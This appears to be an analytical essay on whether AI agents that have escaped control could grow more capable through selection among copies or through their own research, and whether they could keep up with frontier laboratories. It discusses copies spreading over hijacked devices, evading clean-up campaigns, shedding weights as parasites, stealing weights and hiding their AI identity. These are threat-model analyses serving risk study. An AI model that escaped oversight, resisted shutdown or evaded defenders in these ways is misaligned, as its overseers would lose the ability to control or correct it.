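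People also correct these systems in ways that are easy to overlook. In Xu's early trials, scaffolds filled up with rules that suited only individual tasks, so he limited how many lines each revision could add. Gao and colleagues noticed that their recorded agents kept making the same mistakes, so they wrote extra guidance, and the share of usable sessions then rose from 42 to 56 per cent. An escaped agent could download the published results of such corrections, but it would have to notice new kinds of mistakes itself. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were bad at noticing their mistakes, even when reviewers pointed them out.

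Interruptions matter least for notes and scaffolds. These are mostly small text files, so an agent can back up earlier versions in several places and recover them after losing a machine. Training is more vulnerable because the agent must save far larger files and find another suitable machine before it can continue. A long research project also requires remembering why earlier ideas failed, so an agent that kept losing copies of itself would depend heavily on the quality of its notes.

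## Would natural selection among copies make them more capable?

Unlike the experiments with notes and scaffolds, natural selection doesn't need anyone to judge which changes are improvements. Copies that stay running and spread leave more copies, so whatever helped them do so becomes more common. This was Segerie's first reason for expecting escaped agents to improve.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the fullest case that selection would make AI agents more capable, though he writes mostly about agents that companies deploy. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so he expects companies that use the first kind to outcompete the others. After many rounds of competition, he expects the most influential AIs to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether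 or not they intend to. He argues that more accurate, efficient and adaptable agents would also spread more. But selection could increase selfishness without increasing ability, or the reverse.

### Do copies of an agent meet the conditions?

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, their successors must resemble them, and some variants must reproduce more than others. He thinks AIs meet all three easily, but escaped agents meet them less easily than he suggests.

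Copying a model's weights rarely introduces variation, because computers routinely detect and correct copying errors. An error that slipped through would usually either have no noticeable effect or damage the model. Copies may still behave differently because models usually choose their words partly at random, but later copies don't inherit a lucky choice unless the copy that made it writes it down. Variation that later copies can inherit has to come from changes to notes, prompts or scaffolds, from fine-tuning, or from switching to a different model.

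Copies can easily inherit notes from one another, perhaps too easily for selection to have much effect. If one copy sends a useful note to all the others, they all improve within minutes, and no difference remains for selection to act on. Selection would matter more among groups of copies that avoid contact with other groups for security.

Some copies will certainly leave more successors than others, but often through luck. One lands on a server that nobody checks, and another on a router whose owner restarts it the next day. Only differences that successors inherit can accumulate. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of selection, separates the two effects that matter here:

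change in average ability = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a copy's ability, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between its successors' ability and its own. The first term measures whether more capable copies leave more successors, and the second measures how ability changes from a copy to its successors.

Suppose half the copies score 10 on some test and leave 2 successors each, while the other half score 12 and leave 2.2. The average score rises from 11 to about 11.05. If successors lose a few notes and score 0.05 lower than their parents, that cancels the gain. If the more capable copies leave fewer successors, selection makes the population less capable.

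### When the simplest copies win

The same thing happened to RNA molecules in a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After a short time they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they kept repeating this. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its original length, and the enzyme copied it much faster. The RNA could no longer produce a working virus, but it could still be copied in the tube because the experimenters supplied the enzyme.

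For an escaped agent, the equivalent of shorter RNA is a smaller model. Zhou and Freeman estimate that Qwen3.5-9B could set up a new copy on television boxes in less than half the time that the larger Gemma model would need. If the Qwen population doubled every 40 hours and the Gemma population every 110 hours, then after 30 days one Qwen copy would have about 262,000 descendants and one Gemma copy about 93, so almost the whole population would run the smaller model.

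There is a minimum size, because a copy must be capable enough to take over the next machine, and in their tests no model that small completed the whole sequence. Spiegelman's RNA likewise had to keep the parts the enzyme needed to recognise it. On hijacked devices, selection would therefore favour the smallest model that can still take over the next machine, and any ready-made tool that makes this easier lowers the minimum size.

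A stronger tendency to stay running, by contrast, needs hardly any ability. A single line in a prompt may be enough to produce it, and copies that shut down on request leave fewer successors. Segerie's expectation that selection would favour self-preservation is therefore better supported than his expectation about ability.

### What digital organisms did

Self-copying programs are a closer comparison to AI agents than RNA is. *The artificial life lesson* describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Tom Ray wrote in 1990. It has about thirty instructions, and the programs on it copy themselves with random errors and compete for memory and processing time.

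Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Soon parasites of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Hosts became resistant, and some programs began to exploit the parasites. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such systems have also produced deception and arms races without human direction.

But most of the successful programs became shorter, and the smallest that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions. A few became more sophisticated, for example by copying several instructions in each pass of a loop instead of one. Relations between programs grew more complex for a while, and then the runs produced little that was new.

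Escaped agents could have parasites too. A copy might drop its own weights, keep only its text files, and send its requests to a model that another copy is running. It would spread much faster because it would have so little data to move. If many copies did this, they would overload the few that still ran a model.

Avida, a later system in the same tradition, shows how selection can build up ability. Experimenters give a program extra processing time if it performs logical operations on numbers. In 2003 Richard Lenski and three colleagues reported an experiment with a difficult operation called EQU, which checks whether two numbers match bit by bit. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Ability grew where the environment rewarded both the ability and each small step towards it. Once a program can perform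 every rewarded operation, nothing favours further ability.

A hijacked television box provides the same computing power to a capable copy as to a less capable one, so a population on such devices is closer to Spiegelman's test tube. A population that pays rent from freelance work is closer to Avida, because better work earns more and pays for more copies. Even there, selection would favour skills that raise income with each small improvement. Slightly better notes bring in slightly more income, but partly knowing how to train a better model brings in nothing and takes up computing power. That skill would be as hard to evolve as EQU was without rewards for simpler functions.

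### Defenders who adapt

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in April 2026. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they warn that any imperfect control defenders place on AI reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

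This kind of selection can be very fast. Suppose one copy in a thousand reloads itself after a restart, and a clean-up campaign based on restarts removes all the others. A population of 29,000 falls to 29, and every survivor has the trait. If the population doubles every three days, it is back to its old size in a month, and the same campaign no longer works.

However, resistant bacteria are no more intelligent than the ones they replace, because a defence favours whatever gets around that particular defence. The three researchers themselves point out that rabies, a simple virus, manipulates the mammals it infects, so a replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent. This supports Segerie's worry about a lasting nuisance more than it supports the idea that the copies would become more capable.

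Selection is more likely to make the copies more capable if defenders keep changing their methods. A fixed trick then works only until the next update, so a copy has to work out new ones to keep surviving. If the population ran several different models, repeated clean-ups might favour the more capable ones even though they are larger. But selection would then only be choosing among models that companies had already made.

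Boudry compares the contest between escaped agents and defenders to the one between malware and antivirus companies. Neither side has won permanently after decades, even though some viruses alter their own code. He expects defenders to use well-behaved AIs to hunt escaped agents. The history of malware is reassuring about the balance between attack and defence, but it provides little evidence about selection, because human programmers made most of the improvements on both sides.

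### Agents that choose their own changes

An agent can study why a copy failed, write several alternatives and keep the best, instead of waiting for a lucky error. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much time this could save. In its mathematical model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A population grows fastest in the long run if its members divide themselves between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. The conditions then change, so that one action's success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions.

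Lo and Zhao measured how many generations pass before the growth lost to outdated behaviour falls to 1 per cent of its initial level:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus inherited learning that closes a tenth of the gap each generation | 22 |
| The same, plus one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten trial variants per generation | 3.9 |

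Selection is slow here because the better-adapted individuals are rare at first and multiply only about 8 per cent faster per generation than the rest. If they began as one in a million, selection alone would need roughly 57 more generations. If there were none at the start, selection would never succeed, because the model leaves out mutation, but learning and search would still work.

The exact figures depend on the settings. Lo and Zhao assume that every attempt at learning moves behaviour in the right direction, but the collapsed training runs at Prime Intellect show that this is optimistic. Their model has a fixed best behaviour, so it describes how fast a population catches up with a change and gives no reason to expect ability to rise without limit.

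They also examine an agent that tests its variants against the wrong target. More search takes it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its own scores keep improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because individuals with the right behaviour still leave more offspring, but it removes small errors slowly. If the tests aim at 55 per cent where 60 is best, the correct behaviour's growth advantage over the wrong one is about a sixteenth of its advantage over the old 40 per cent.

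So selection might be useful to an escaped population mainly as a check on its own tests. A copy that trained on its test questions and wrongly concluded that it had improved would earn less or lose machines sooner, so it would leave fewer descendants. The improvements would come from the agents' own research. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry list this kind of deliberate design, along with the inheritance of acquired traits, among the reasons AI could evolve faster than living things. But an agent that is bad at designing improvements wouldn't become good at it just because its notes are easy to inherit.

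### Generations against release dates

Hendrycks writes that several AI generations could fit into "a matter of minutes". Palisade's Qwen agent needed about 50 minutes for each hop between machines, and on cheap devices a generation would last days. Once a population stops growing, a generation lasts about as long as the average copy survives.

Suppose a variant starts as one copy in 10,000 and leaves 10 per cent more successors per generation than the rest. It needs about 97 generations to make up half the population. That takes three and a half days if a generation lasts 50 minutes, 290 days if it lasts three days, and more than two and a half years if it lasts ten days. In 290 days, at the pace Epoch AI has measured, the best models gain about 11 points on its Capabilities Index, and an agent that downloads open models gets similar gains some months later. At three days a generation, selection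 would therefore take most of a year to spread one modest advantage, which might be a set of notes written for a model that was out of date by then.

Selection on prompts and notes could go faster, because copies can exchange small text files in seconds and don't need a new machine for each variant. But an agent that tries a hundred prompts on one server and keeps the best is selecting by its own tests, with all their limits, instead of by survival.

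Biologists and philosophers still disagree about how soon this could happen. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, compares AI development so far to the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems to keep and mostly keep obedient ones. Both sides accept that this is no longer reassuring once AIs escape human control, and *The Selfish Machine* concedes that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to emerge, unless someone programmed it. At three days per generation, a thousand generations would take about eight years.

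Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that nobody should be confident about timing when improvements may speed one another up and the possible harm is so large. They grant that the self-copying seen in experiments is not yet a result of evolution, but think it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it doesn't show that selection would make copies more capable, and they give no measured rate. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable signs that a deployed system has become able to evolve. For an escaped agent, one such sign would be copies that pass on their differences, with the more capable copies leaving more successors. Nobody has reported this in a population of AI agents spreading without human control.

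## Would its improvement speed up, and could it keep pace with the leading laboratories?

An escaped agent's progress would speed up if better software helped its research more than the growing difficulty of finding further improvements slowed it. Economists have a standard equation for these two effects, and several groups have tried to measure its terms for AI.

### A growth equation with two opposing forces

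Call the level of an agent's software S. It doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, either because copies run more cheaply or because each copy is more capable. If the agent has computing power C, its research effort is C × S, and its software improves at the rate

growth rate of S = a(C × S)^λ × S^(−β) = aC^λ·S^(λ−β)

The growth rate is the fraction by which S rises each month, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed. The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find.

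If C stays fixed, growth accelerates when λ exceeds β and is exponential when the two are equal. When λ is smaller, growth slows but never stops. Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, which is above 1 when growth accelerates. A ratio of 1.2 means that each doubling of all the research done so far produces 1.2 doublings of software.

Now compare a laboratory with an agent that starts with the same software but has one ten-thousandth of the computing power. With λ = 0.5, the agent improves at (1/10,000)^0.5, or one hundredth, of the laboratory's speed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months. At that pace for the laboratory, the agent's first doubling takes 300 months, or 25 years. Later doublings depend on β:

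| β | Each later doubling takes | Laboratory's first ten doublings | Agent's first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% less time | 22 months | 187 years |
| 0.5 | the same time | 30 months | 250 years |
| 0.6 | 7% more time | 42 months | 348 years |

In the first row, the agent's growth is faster than exponential, but it still takes almost two centuries to do what the laboratory does in under two years, because acceleration helps most when progress is already fast.

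The result is sensitive to λ. At 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's median, the agent improves at 1/250 of the laboratory's speed, but at 0.3 this rises to 1/16, because the laboratory then wastes most of its extra computing power on duplicated work. A low λ therefore keeps an agent with little computing power closer to the laboratories, but it also makes the agent's improvement less likely to speed up, because that requires λ to exceed β.

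### Letting the computing power grow

An agent that earns or steals machines can raise C. A hundredfold increase, from one ten-thousandth of the laboratory's computing power to one hundredth, would raise its speed from a hundredth of the laboratory's to a tenth. If the laboratory had a million H100-equivalents, the agent would need to go from 100 chips to 10,000. The laboratories are growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so an agent would have to more than triple its chips every year to keep its share of that stock.

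Better software might also get the agent more machines, by making its copies better at paid work or at breaking into computers. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so that growth slows on fixed hardware. If each doubling of software let the agent increase its computing power, C, by more than 15 per cent, growth would accelerate. This is the best case for runaway growth from a small start. Growth would slow again once the population reached its carrying capacity, because C would then be fixed.

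The kind of machine the agent runs on also matters. In Davidson and Houlden's calculation, thirty times as many researchers would speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while the same researchers thinking thirty times as fast would speed it up 5.5-fold. A botnet of television boxes provides the less useful of the two, since it runs a great many researchers very slowly.

### How large are the returns to research?

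Estimates of the returns depend heavily on judgement, as one by Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, shows. They start from computer vision, where the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. Then they reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines that make new discoveries possible, and to 1.2 because returns usually worsen as a field matures.

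Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think progress is about 60 per cent likely to accelerate at first. They also think it about 60 per cent likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that more than ten years would. For all these estimates, they assume AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with thirty equally capable systems that think thirty times as fast as a human.

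Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their answer depends on guesses, and call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. For example, without the doubling for more capable models, the final figure would be about 0.6 and growth would slow.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses more recent data and splits the question in two. For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, AI has to take over research tasks from people fast enough, and it also has to get cheaper to run fast enough. He finds that the first condition probably holds, with a return of 3.45, and that the second is on the borderline. The efficiency of AI has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates, including two by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs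 experiments*:

| Basis of the estimate | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mostly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, adjusted (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies wholly above 1. Both of Tadepalli's conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as the probability of runaway progress. His calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could make the result too optimistic. It also counts the possibility that AI becomes much better than the best humans at choosing what to investigate only as a gain in efficiency, which could make the result too pessimistic.

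These are estimates for laboratories, and an escaped agent would probably do worse, for two reasons.

In Tadepalli's model, people do the research tasks that AI can't yet do, and no amount of AI labour makes up for leaving any of them undone. An agent has no research staff, so if it couldn't do one essential task, its research output in this model would be zero. In practice it could copy published solutions, hire people without revealing that it was an AI, or do the task badly. But the laboratories can speed up before their AI can do every task, and an agent on its own might not be able to speed up that early.

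The other reason is that many efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. Tadepalli cites a study of the methods behind a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Methods that depend on size account for a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6, or about 9 per cent a year, applies to small and large runs alike. If an agent with little hardware could make only gains of this second kind, its return would be about 0.1, far below the dividing line.

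The best reply to this comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who suggest that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they kept getting larger machines and had no reason to look for other kinds. Academic laboratories with few chips already look for methods that suit small training runs. An agent with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to do the same, though nobody knows how much there is to find.

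### Do experiments set the limit?

Testing ideas takes chips. If thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing and designing tests better, then abundant AI labour could keep speeding up progress on fixed hardware. If it can't, progress will soon depend on how many experiments the chips can run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing and researchers substitute for each other, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, the two are good substitutes. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when the relative price of staff rises by 1 per cent. An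 elasticity above 1 means that one can largely stand in for the other, while zero means that more of one is useless without more of the other.

They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which leaves runaway progress possible. They got −0.10 when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, on the view that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the model it is meant to improve. That second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero and all but rules out runaway progress.

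The data are too limited to show which is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They say their second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much over time.

Tom Davidson disputes the second answer in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. If the number of these experiments limited progress in methods, that progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did. He adds that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as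 many experiments at a given level of ability.

This is a strong reply, but the evidence on scale weakens it. Progress may have held up because each larger generation of machines made new methods worthwhile, which wouldn't happen on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill find that accounting for the limit on experiments cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. They reason that about two-thirds of research effort comes from computing for experiments, so if that stays fixed, better AI can raise only the remaining third. Davidson himself gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective training computing 100,000-fold within a year despite the limit.

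Even if research labour can substitute for experiments, this helps an escaped agent less than it helps a laboratory. A laboratory that automates its research gains far more labour than its human staff provide. The agent's labour consists of copies that run on chips, so if it has one ten-thousandth of a laboratory's chips, it is short of labour as well as experiments. Substitution helps it only if its machines can run copies but are too slow or too scattered to train models.

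In a version of his formula that Davidson thinks is close to the pessimistic end of what is likely, unlimited labour on today's chips would speed up progress at most about 32-fold. That limit falls in proportion to the number of chips. An agent with one ten-thousandth as many chips could therefore reach at most 0.3 per cent of the laboratory's present pace, or about 6 per cent if λ is 0.5, however capable its copies were.

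Training time is another obstacle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an earlier report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, notes that each new generation of a model can take months to train, and argues that better methods will shorten this. But a training run that takes a laboratory three months would take 2,500 years for an agent with one ten-thousandth of the laboratory's chips. The methods would have to improve a great deal before the agent could build a successor from scratch, and until then it would have to modify existing models.

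### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether current AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating on its own. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, how much research effort increases with one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and how much the index rises when software becomes more efficient. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

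They take the first as 1 and the third as about 6.5, so the second has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point, well below the required 15 per cent.

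The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the staff's own impressions, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would work out to only 4 per cent per point.

However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, that would be 19 per cent a point, enough for the loop to sustain itself already. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is therefore better evidence about the past year and a half than about the next.

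They also explain why an acceleration might be brief. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient but doesn't improve the other. The total computing needed would fall by only about half. Progress would jump and then stall until AI could improve the second process too.

An experiment by METR seems to show such a spurt. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. This was a single run on one task. If it is typical, an escaped agent could afford most of the improvements agents can find, and more money wouldn't get it much further.

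Even if the acceleration lasted, it might be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get rapidly better at work that a computer can check, such as making programs faster, without improving as much at other work. An agent that improved this way might keep making itself cheaper to run without getting better at finding customers or staying hidden.

An outsider who sees only how fast an agent is improving might misjudge whether the improvement is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a reproduction number for improvements, like the one for a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. A system can pass that point before anyone sees it accelerate, and fast progress can also happen below it. For example, an escaped agent that downloaded a much better open-weight model would suddenly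 improve without any self-amplification.

### Leaks, secrets and faster laboratories

An agent with a hundredth of a laboratory's speed can stay close only by using the laboratory's results. Suppose the laboratory's software level doubles every three months and everything the laboratory learns becomes public after six months. The agent would then always be two doublings behind, at a quarter of the laboratory's software level, however few chips it had.

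That delay puts the agent further behind if the laboratories speed up. If their software began to double every month, a six-month delay would leave the agent six doublings behind, at 1/64 of their level instead of a quarter. It would fall further behind even though it was improving faster than ever. Faster research could also shorten the delay, since open developers have AI researchers too, but they would have to speed up by as much as the leaders did.

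Secrecy has a different effect, because the agent never gets the improvements that a laboratory keeps secret. If the laboratory gained eight doublings in two years and only half of them became public, the agent would gain four. The gap would widen 16-fold in that time and keep widening. Companies have a growing reason to keep their methods secret, because a method that speeds up research is worth more when it also helps to find the next one.

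Stealing the newest weights would let the agent catch up, but if the old pace continued, it would be four doublings behind again within a year. It would also lack the code and data used to produce the model. If it stole the laboratory's methods too, it could repeat the laboratory's work, but at a hundredth of the speed.

### What a pause would change

The laboratories might also stop training. Greenblatt worried that an escaped agent could overtake them during a slowdown, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of what that would take. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards.

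An agent improving at a hundredth of a laboratory's speed makes as much progress in two weeks as the laboratory does in about three and a half hours. These pauses were also one company's decisions, and its competitors could carry on. They were far too short and narrow to help an escaped agent noticeably, so they are weak evidence of what a long, general halt would do.

For that, the growth equation gives a rough answer. Suppose that every laboratory stops for five years, that λ and β are equal, and that the agent starts six months, or two doublings, behind:

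| Agent's share of a laboratory's computing power | Time per doubling | Progress in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 25 years | 15% better |
| 1/100 | 2.5 years | four times better, level with the laboratories |

So Greenblatt's worry is sound for a large agent and a long pause. If a laboratory has a million H100-equivalents, the second agent needs 10,000, which would cost about $440 million over the five years at $1 an hour each. Ngo replied that a world able to enforce a pause could also throttle escaped agents. That reply is strongest against a large agent, because an operation of that size is hard to hide. A small hidden agent could survive the pause but would hardly gain on anyone.

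The agent would also lose its main source of improvement if the pause covered the developers of open models. At the old pace, their releases could give it up to four doublings a year. The smaller agent's own research would produce one doubling in 25 years, so it would lose up to about a hundred times as much progress as it could make itself.

A pause that applied only to the closed laboratories would help the agent much more. Open developers could keep improving their models until they caught up, and the agent would download each new model. The laboratories' lead over the agent would shrink by months, almost entirely because of other people's work.
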